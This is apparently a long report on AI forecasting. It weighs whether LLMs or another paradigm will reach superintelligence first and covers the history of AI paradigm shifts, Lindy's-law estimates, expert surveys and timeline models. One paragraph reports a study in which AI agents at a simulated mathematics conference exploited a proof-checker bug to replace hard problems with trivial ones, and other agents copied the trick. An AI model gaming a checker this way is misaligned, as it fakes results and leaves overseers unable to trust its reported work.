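LLM developers have already absorbed much of reinforcement learning (RL), which may explain why time horizons started growing faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that they now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up a large share of computing budgets. If RL uses 1% of a developer's budget, the developer can multiply it by ten and spend only 9% more. If RL uses half the budget, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Later training stages already use computing power comparable to pretraining's, so developers may not be able to scale up RL for little extra money much longer. METR's findings at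 Anthropic show no slowdown yet.

Researchers disagree about how much of an LLM's skill now comes from RL. Byrnes attributes nearly all of it to imitation, while others think trial and error has taught recent models things their training text could not. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models often solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. RL seemed to make good answers more likely without adding many new ones.

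NVIDIA's Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with RL for longer and on a wider range of tasks. It solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The two results are compatible if short RL training mostly sharpens existing skills and longer training adds some. Both studies used models much smaller than today's best, so neither shows what share of a leading model's ability comes from RL.

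Continual learning may be the next idea that developers build into language models. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025) proposed *nested learning*, which treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In a standard transformer, one part responds to every new token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Their experimental model, Hope, adds parts that update at intermediate rates, so some information can last longer than the current input without immediately overwriting older knowledge. Hope did slightly better than comparable transformers on language and reasoning tests, but the largest version had only about 1.3 billion weights.

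Hope learns from text, so it is still an LLM. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

Absorption is harder to classify when it changes where a model's knowledge comes from. If the first superintelligence began as a text model but learned mostly by trial and error, Silver could say that RL reached superintelligence first, and an LLM developer could say that LLMs did.

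A forecasting question needs a test that people can apply to the developer's records. It could ask whether the system started from a model pretrained on human text or learned from such a model's outputs. If so, the system would count as an LLM, even if it had learned mostly from experience. A third answer, "hybrid", could cover such cases. The question should also name a panel to decide, because a developer may keep its training methods secret.

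Whether a hybrid counts as a language model matters less for predicting a date. An LLM company that adopts a new method can use its existing data centres, staff and models straight away. Trends in LLM progress would therefore remain a better guide to that system than to one a separate group builds from scratch.

### When language models invent the next paradigm

Another paradigm could also reach superintelligence first because LLMs helped invent it. If another paradigm is necessary, LLM agents might find it before people do. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can speed up this research even before they reach AGI.

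In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disputes the prediction that LLMs will invent their successor. He expects them to help with the discovery, but in the way that Google or the programming library PyTorch already helps researchers. He also isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery. Most AI safety researchers already work on the period before the shift, while he wants to prepare for the more dangerous period after it.

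Byrnes's first reply has become less convincing since he wrote it in June 2025. LLM agents now sometimes choose an experiment, run it and correct their own mistakes, which PyTorch doesn't do. Byrnes also thinks the path to brain-like AI depends mainly on researchers testing ideas on small models. Agents can run many such experiments with little compute, so this research should be easier to automate than work that needs a giant training run.

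So far, agents seem much better at carrying out research than at having important ideas. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4% per step. The AI models could spend up to $10,000 and started from a version that people had improved 78 times, but they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and two leading contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

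*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers say current agents reach only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. People had already made most of these in the NanoGPT contest, but in a new paradigm they would all still be available. Even if a person had the central idea, agents could then make the easy improvements very quickly. That would shorten the period between the first promising result and superintelligence, which Byrnes already expects to be brief.

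It is less clear whether help from LLMs also narrows their lead over the other route. Suppose that, at the pace of human research, LLMs were six years from superintelligence and another route ten. If agents doubled the speed of LLM research but made the search for a new idea only 20% faster, LLMs would be three years away and the other route just over eight, so the LLMs' lead would grow from four years to just over five. The other route would benefit more than LLMs only if LLMs plateaued, or if agents got much better at judging which untested ideas were worth pursuing.

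Byrnes's second reply makes sense for someone who studies the safety of the new system, but who or what invents it matters to a forecaster. If only very capable LLMs can find the next paradigm, its arrival date depends on LLM progress, and people will probably see advanced AI at work before the paradigm changes. If a few people can find it on their own, it could arrive much earlier and with less warning.

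The definition of a non-LLM route doesn't depend on who invented the system, so forecasters should ask separately who made the decisive discovery. The answer would be "LLMs" if LLM agents proposed the central learning method and people only set the goal and supplied the computers. Otherwise, someone who expected LLMs to stall and someone who expected them to automate AI research could both claim to have been right.

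### When AGI and superintelligence have different routes

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, leaves open the possibility that LLMs might match people but not go far beyond them. It considers four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, which can happen together: more scale, a paradigm shift, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues expect that a paradigm shift would most likely follow if researchers could no longer get much further by extending the current paradigm. Their examples of a shift include training with RL from the start and building in an explicit world model, which overlap with Silver's and LeCun's proposals.

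Genewein and colleagues also describe a problem that might force such a shift. A model trained on recordings of other people's decisions can mistake its own actions for evidence. For example, a model might learn from the notes of doctors who had seen each patient's X-ray, although it can't see the X-rays itself. In those notes, "fracture" reliably means that the patient has one, so if the model writes "fracture" as a guess, it may then treat the guess as fact. Practice with real consequences can correct this, and newer models have improved, but the researchers can't rule out that some such faults will need a different kind of training.

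A new paradigm would face obstacles of its own. If forming truly new concepts requires contact with the physical world, as Genewein and colleagues' "abstraction barrier" hypothesis suggests, the speed of experiments would limit progress. Research may also get harder, as it has for computer chips, where keeping up the historical rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think that AIs doing research could offset this, because the effective computing power available to run them grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number that could be run would grow 18-fold in about 15 months.

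Judging the results may be a harder problem to solve. In one study, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Agents searching for a new paradigm could exploit a flawed test in the same way, and people would struggle to notice if the agents' abilities were superhuman.

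LLMs could also reach superintelligence without any single model becoming much smarter than a person. If each copy were about as capable as a human expert, developers could run millions of copies and organise them into something like a giant research institute. Such a group might meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. It isn't clear that copies of one model would work together well enough to do so, because they might all make the same mistakes.

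Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI itself still needs "one or two big ideas" at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. But if developers can add such an idea to an LLM, the need for it would not mean that another route arrived first.

Which kind of system arrives first can depend on the milestone. For example, LLMs could be the first to reach AGI, in 2029, and a system that learns only from experience could be the first to reach superintelligence, in 2031. Forecasts often leave the milestone vague. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz notes that people who compare AI timelines are often talking about different things, such as automating AI research and being able to do every digital task.

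A good forecasting question would specify that the milestone is superintelligence and whether a group of AIs counts as one system, and it would be only about which kind of system gets there first. In the example, this question could be resolved in 2031 even though the LLMs' date *L* would remain unknown. The new system might have replaced LLMs by 2033, so nobody would ever learn whether they could have reached superintelligence that year.

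## How often AI has changed paradigm

AI researchers have changed their main method several times since the 1950s, and most of them didn't expect the changes. This history is one of the few sources of evidence on how soon another method could replace language models. It supports only a rough estimate, because there have been few changes and people disagree about which ones count.

### From hand-written rules to learning

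In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. The New York Times expected its successors to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of their own existence, as Transformer recounts. But a single-layer network could learn only simple distinctions, and nobody knew how to train deeper ones efficiently. By 1971 most of the field preferred rules that programmers wrote by hand. Herbert Simon, a founder of that approach, had been just as optimistic in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

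AI research had moved from rules to machine learning by the early 2000s. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), published in MIT Technology Review, tracked the words in 25 years of AI abstracts. Words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" became much rarer, while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common. Learning from data took about forty years to go from a promising demonstration to the field's main approach.

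Hao also suggested that the era of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might soon end, because techniques had risen and fallen so often before. Seven years later, deep learning is still dominant. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, which is to see a paradigm as the end point while it is dominant. People hailed symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning in turn as a new age of AI, and all three gave way to successors that built on them.

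### The image-recognition result of 2012

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with several layers. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But neural networks did badly on larger images, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, which find the best boundary between categories. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course that gave the article's writer the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

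At the same university, Fei-Fei Li was assembling ImageNet, which grew to 14 million pictures. Few researchers thought so much data would help, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between them. Li had thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact", but in 2012 Hinton's team entered one called AlexNet. It mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures, while every other entry in the three contests got at least 25% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

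AlexNet's design differed little from that of LeCun's networks in the 1990s, but it was much larger, with 60 million weights compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. LeCun couldn't have trained a network that size at the time because he didn't have powerful enough chips or enough pictures. The idea had been available for about twenty years, but researchers had good reason to neglect it, because it didn't work very well with the computers and data they had.

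### When games seemed the way to general intelligence

DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both began by training reinforcement learning agents in games and simulations. They hoped that agents would become more general as their environments became more varied. The basic algorithms dated from the 1980s, and in 2013 DeepMind combined them with deep networks to play Atari games. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for developing general intelligence by training agents on a large collection of games, websites and other software. In 2019 OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complex team game.

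Meanwhile, Google researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, mainly as a better way to translate text. OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model in 2018, and GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a larger model of this kind could do many tasks nobody had trained it for. Some leading researchers still expected RL to get further than language models. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, argued that powerful RL agents could be a way to achieve AGI. ChatGPT came out 18 months later, and Google's AI teams rushed to catch up.

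Reinforcement learning never became the main route to general-purpose AI, although it returned as a later stage in training language models. DeepMind's researchers were among the best informed in the world and had plenty of money and impressive results, but a method designed for translation overtook theirs. The next successful method may also be missing from current lists of candidates, including the five proposals in this report.

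### Alexander's estimate

The writer Scott Alexander turned this kind of record into a forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to people who say that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. His argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He gives an example in another post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If you know only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely.

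The formula behind the rule is easy to derive. Suppose a state of affairs has lasted *a* years and will last *T* years in total, and that someone observes it at a random moment. The fraction of its life that has passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The state ends within *x* more years if *T* is less than *a* + *x*, which means that *a*/*T* is more than *a*/(*a* + *x*). The chance of that is

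1 − *a*/(*a* + *x*) = *x*/(*a* + *x*)

The chance reaches 50% when *x* = *a* and 25% when *x* = *a*/3. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important change within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes those periods 16 years and about five. Even someone who thinks AGI needs a change this large should therefore allow a 25% chance that the change comes in the next three to five years. That is roughly when people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI.

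The formula also gives a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. For the transformer, this is about 11% a year now, but would fall below 6% after another nine years without a change. Because the rate falls, there is a 10% chance that the wait will exceed 81 years. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that the average wait is infinite, so nine years is not the expected wait.

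Alexander estimates a 25% chance of a discovery as important as the LLM within three years, but such a discovery might still not be enough for AGI. People thought several earlier paradigms would be enough, and they were wrong. If the next one has a one-in-three chance of being enough, the chance of discovering a paradigm that leads to AGI within those three years is about 8%.

### Which change starts the clock

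The formula's result depends heavily on which event starts the count. The table shows the result for five of the landmarks on Alexander's list, measured from 2026.

| Last change | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
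| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander chooses a row by asking how distantly the first AGI will be related to LLMs. Silver, Sutton and LeCun all plan to use deep learning, so the transformer's row fits their proposals best. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so the row below arguably fits his proposal better.

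Small changes in the start dates have little effect on the medians. Under this report's definition, a transformer is an architecture, not a paradigm, so the count should start when developers began pretraining transformers on text, in about 2018. That lowers the median from nine years to eight. Starting modern deep learning with AlexNet in 2012 lowers its median from 16 years to 14.

Counting the reasoning models of 2024 as a paradigm changes the answer much more, raising the chance of another change within five years from 36% to 71%. But the 71% is the chance of a change about as large as reasoning models, which didn't help any other route overtake LLMs. OpenAI's competitors had their own reasoning models within months. A forecaster who counts these models therefore gets an earlier date for a less important event. This report doesn't count them as a new paradigm because they still get most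 of their knowledge from text.

Another of Alexander's readers notes that in 2018 the formula would have predicted a new paradigm within about a year. It would have given transformers a one-in-nine chance of lasting the eight years they have lasted since then. One poor result doesn't refute the formula, which should sometimes be wrong by that much. The more serious problem is that people tend to ask the question when AI is in the news, often just after a breakthrough, rather than at random moments, and the formula then gives dates that are too early. This bias is probably smaller now, nine years after the transformer.

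The formula also uses only the time since the last change and ignores earlier ones. If changes happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in the next *x* years is

1 − *e*^(−*rx*)

The leading approach to AI has changed about four times in 70 years, first to rules, then to statistical learning, deep learning and language models. That rate gives a 44% chance of another change within ten years. Alexander's list has three changes since 2010, which would give 85%. Counting only the transformer over the same period gives 46%. The estimate therefore depends more on what counts as a change than on the formula.

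One reader argues that the next change should come sooner because the gaps between changes are getting shorter. On Alexander's list, they have shrunk from seven years to five and then to two. But recent changes often seem more important than they will in twenty years, and a historian in 2050 might treat the transformer, chatbots and reasoning models as a single development.

### From invention to use

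A new method may also take a long time to become useful.

| Method | Invented | Became dominant | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | late 1950s | early 2000s | about 40 years |
| Deep networks trained with backpropagation | 1986 (popularised) | 2012 | 26 years |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| RL agents as a route to AGI | 1980s | never | – |

Alexander expects the next delay to be short. He says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they could immediately use the enormous data centres they now have for a new method. The history of AlexNet supports him, since a lack of chips and pictures had held neural networks back. His argument is weaker for methods that need more than computing power. World models need far more video of people and robots at work, and an Oak agent would have to gather experience in real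 time.

With a delay of *d* years, the chance that a method comes into use within *x* years becomes (*x* − *d*)/(*a* + *x* − *d*), for *x* greater than *d*. If we count from the transformer, a two-year delay lowers the ten-year chance from 53% to 47%, and a five-year delay lowers it to 36%.

Long delays also mean that the next dominant method may already exist. The method that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was already being used to read cheques in 2000. The options in Sutton's Oak date from 1999, and LeCun's JEPA from 2022. If one of these ideas is right, forecasters need to work out what is holding it back and when that will change, rather than predict a discovery.

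If nobody has found the idea for the next paradigm yet, it may be harder to find than earlier ones. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and that AI systems will soon add to it. He thinks such growth usually keeps the time between advances about constant. But many of the new researchers work on LLMs, and he thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling still works. One reader answers that smaller labs have a strong reason to try other ideas now because they can't compete on scale.

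If scaling stops working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where LLMs left off. LLM trends would then be a good guide to the date of AGI even if LLMs never become AGI. The history of AI gives little support for such a short gap, since neural networks stalled in the 1990s and didn't recover until 2012. Alexander's own example of aircraft speed also shows that a successor may never come. New kinds of engine raised the speed record to about 3,500 km/h, but after that nobody had enough reason to develop a better one. AI companies have a much stronger incentive to continue, so a gap of months is possible if one of the existing proposals works.

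### How much progress came from a few changes

Changes in AI can be compared by how much computing they save. In the MIT study that Byrnes cites, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and found that most innovations had brought only small gains.

Replacing the architecture made much more difference. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks commonly used for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated that all the changes since 2012 had made training 3,360 times more efficient, or nearly 12 doublings. The transformer accounted for about 8.5 of these doublings, a 2022 correction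 to the balance between model size and data for 1.9, and everything else for about 1.4.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Researchers also know less about how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain at 22,000 times. The difference could come from better data or from innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

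The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run, so the apparent rate of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. The efficiency of one type of modern transformer grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as training runs get larger, even without new ideas, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend may be counting on gains that today's models already have.

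These results are good evidence that rare, large changes matter, but weaker evidence that another route will overtake LLMs. The largest gain in the study came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which this report counts as a change within a paradigm because both can learn from text. The study also cites an estimate that reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) in pretraining compute would. By this measure, they were a bigger change than the 2022 correction but much smaller than the transformer, which is another reason not to restart the count in 2024.

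### Sudden jumps in other technologies

A new paradigm might also bring a sudden jump in ability. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends. For each new record, it calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate the improvement was worth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of progress. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

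Jumps this large happened in a given trend about once in a thousand years, but they made up 14% of all the progress in the study. The two figures differ so much because many trends covered centuries in which little happened. For a fast-moving field like AI, the share of progress is probably the better guide, though 14% is likely too high because the researchers mostly chose cases that people had suggested as possible jumps.

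Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In the ImageNet image recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that rate it would have reached 23.4% in 2012, so AlexNet's 16.4% was 7 points better, or about three years ahead. Two other ways of measuring progress give four and six years. Two contests are a very short trend, but the best-known paradigm change in AI seems to have put image recognition only a few years ahead. It had a larger effect on the research that followed. Grace found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often came with jumps. Of 15 trends with such changes, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of them.

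Some jumps were also less sudden than they looked. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, which had improved slowly for eighty years. Planes had been flying faster and further since 1903. They did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles, but anyone who followed their range could have seen the jump coming.

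A non-LLM route could arrive in a similar way, improving for years on its own measures before it could do any of the work used to compare LLMs. This would look like the sudden arrival Byrnes expects, but forecasters could get some warning by following those measures. Two candidates are RoboJEPA's prediction error and the amount of practice game-playing programs need. Neither measures general intellectual work, so nobody can yet say what level either would have to reach before such a system overtook LLMs.

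## What surveys and forecasters say

Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask when AGI will arrive, not what kind of system it will be. The best-known exception is a 2025 survey in which most respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, though they didn't necessarily expect another route to overtake LLMs. Timeline models are even less useful for predicting the kind of system, because their main inputs all come from LLMs.

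### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field. The association's president, Francesca Rossi, and 24 other experienced researchers wrote the report and surveyed the association's wider community. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with the optimism of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and concluded that most academics in the field seem to agree with LeCun.

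AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people took part. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which chapters of the survey to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on hype and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI chapter, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

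The survey's respondents may not be typical of the field. The chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, says that its respondents selected themselves. Of them, 79% thought public perception of AI's abilities didn't match reality. If people who dislike hype were also more willing to answer questions about AGI, the survey would exaggerate the field's doubts.

The wording also limits what the result can show. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and "scaling up" leaves out new ideas. Someone who expects developers to reach AGI by adding continual learning to an LLM could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end. In the notation used earlier, a respondent could give that answer without believing *L* = ∞ or *R* < *L*. The respondents also answered before GPT-5 was released, so some may have changed their minds.

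A question in the chapter on reasoning comes closer to addressing the paradigm. Respondents estimated how much of a system would have to use symbolic techniques, such as explicit logic and rules, for it to reason at a human level. About 62% said at least half, which suggests many expected something like the hybrids Gary Marcus favours. But 79% of those who answered this chapter said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they may have been more inclined towards symbolic methods than other researchers. It is also unclear what would make a system half symbolic, since an LLM that solves most problems by writing and running programs might qualify.

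### Dates for AGI

Three of the most widely quoted sets of dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and the forecasting site Metaculus. The institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each of its two main AGI questions by July 2026.

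| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence (2023) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
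| AI Impacts, full automation of labour (2023) | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system that passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system that passes four harder tests | October 2032 |

The institute's definition requires the AI to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in each job. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts give a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date rests on the same assumption.

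Without that assumption, the dates are later. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, this happens in about 2057. The correction is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

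The date also includes the time the panellists take to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, criticises an earlier question that also depended on other panellists' opinions. Everyone could predict that 30% of the panel will describe AI progress as rapid without anyone thinking there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. One defence of such questions is that people may answer more honestly when they predict what others will say.

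The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats such differences as framing effects, meaning that the answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. It also warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to scientific work.

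Metaculus uses specific tests instead of a general standard. For weakly general AI, one system has to pass a type of Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and explore an Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. LLMs can already do much of this, so the 2028 date may partly reflect the detailed rules. For example, the training data can include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on most of the web probably exceeds that limit. For the harder question, the system also has to assemble a complicated model car, so an LLM that surpassed every scientist but couldn't control a robot would not count.

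No definition in the table specifies where the system's knowledge must come from. Metaculus requires a single system rather than a bundle of specialised programs, but an LLM or an Oak agent could meet that requirement. A respondent could give any of these dates while expecting the system to be based on LLMs, world models or something nobody has invented yet.

The institute's panel also forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and AGI twenty years later. Some experts may think LLMs will stall during those twenty years and a new paradigm will take over. Others may think LLMs will spread slowly from software to other jobs. Both views fit the same dates, and the survey didn't ask about paradigms, so we can't tell which view an expert holds.

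The experts may also be underestimating LLMs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the gain expected over about eight months came in 18 days, although one model can be unusually good.

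### Questions that touch on the paradigm

People sometimes mention their opinions about the paradigm when explaining their forecasts. In 2025 the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Most experts with high estimates thought gradual improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially with proof checkers and human collaborators. Those with low ones often argued that LLMs couldn't do it, and some called for entirely new architectures, including neurosymbolic ones. LLMs have made a lot of progress in mathematics since then, which favours the optimists on this question, though success in mathematics may not carry over to work without clear answers.

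In July 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave roughly a 57% chance that a new LLM paradigm would be released by mid-2026. Their market, *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*, requires a significant advance, such as a nearly unlimited context window, and excludes models that are only smarter. Because a new kind of LLM would count, the price doesn't measure the chance traders gave to another route reaching superintelligence first.

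Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists when whole brain emulation, one of the non-LLM routes, would be possible. The median answers were around 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These dates are much later than most forecasts for AGI, which supports Byrnes's view that emulation is unlikely to come first. They aren't evidence against brain-like AI, because a developer could copy the brain's learning method without emulating a whole brain.

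### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a mathematical model that predicts the dates of several AI milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

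By the summer of 2026, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead were combining three methods of estimating when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

- *Task length.* They extend METR's time horizons until models can complete long enough tasks. They consider this a weak method because nobody knows how long is long enough.
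- *Coding speed-up.* They estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extend the trend.
- *Revenue.* The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

They rely most on the coding speed-up. In its simplest form, the calculation is

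*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *u*₀ is the current speed-up, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers currently work twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. If the gain took ten months to double, it would arrive in early 2030.

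The doubling time is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo then raises it to five months, partly because other researchers think the gain is doubling more slowly. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if the overestimate grew over the period.

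All three methods measure LLMs. METR tests agents built on LLMs, the programmers use LLM tools, and the revenue comes mostly from selling access to LLMs. If LeCun's robots became ten times more capable next year, none of the inputs would change. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date. That is reasonable if the main worry is a mistake in one of the methods, but the agreement shouldn't reassure someone who expects LLMs to plateau, because a plateau would make all three wrong.

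The model treats better algorithms as part of a fairly smooth increase in effective compute. A new idea that improves LLMs fits this trend, but a system that learns from a different source of knowledge doesn't. The forecasters then adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead reduces the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The unknowns they allow for may include a change of paradigm, but they don't describe a separate adjustment for one. Their forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no slowdown by governments or companies.

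Genewein and colleagues make a similar choice. They mention possible shifts such as analog computing and networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do. But they mostly discuss improvements to current methods, because such shifts are so hard to predict. This is sensible, since there is little data on anything else, but when a forecast leaves out paradigm changes, readers can easily conclude that the forecaster thinks such changes are unlikely.

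### What prominent researchers expect

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. LeCun went further and said LLMs would never reach it, as Fortune (2026) reported. The table compares their views with others from about the same period.

| Person | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By March 2025 | AGI could come "as early as 2026" |
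| Steven Byrnes, Astera Institute | June 2025 | LLMs won't reach superintelligence; the decisive passage to it will probably start 5 to 25 years later |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | October 2025 | AGI is about ten years away |
| A forum author | October 2025 | Less than a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | AI is returning to an "age of research" |
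| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | January 2026 | LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence |
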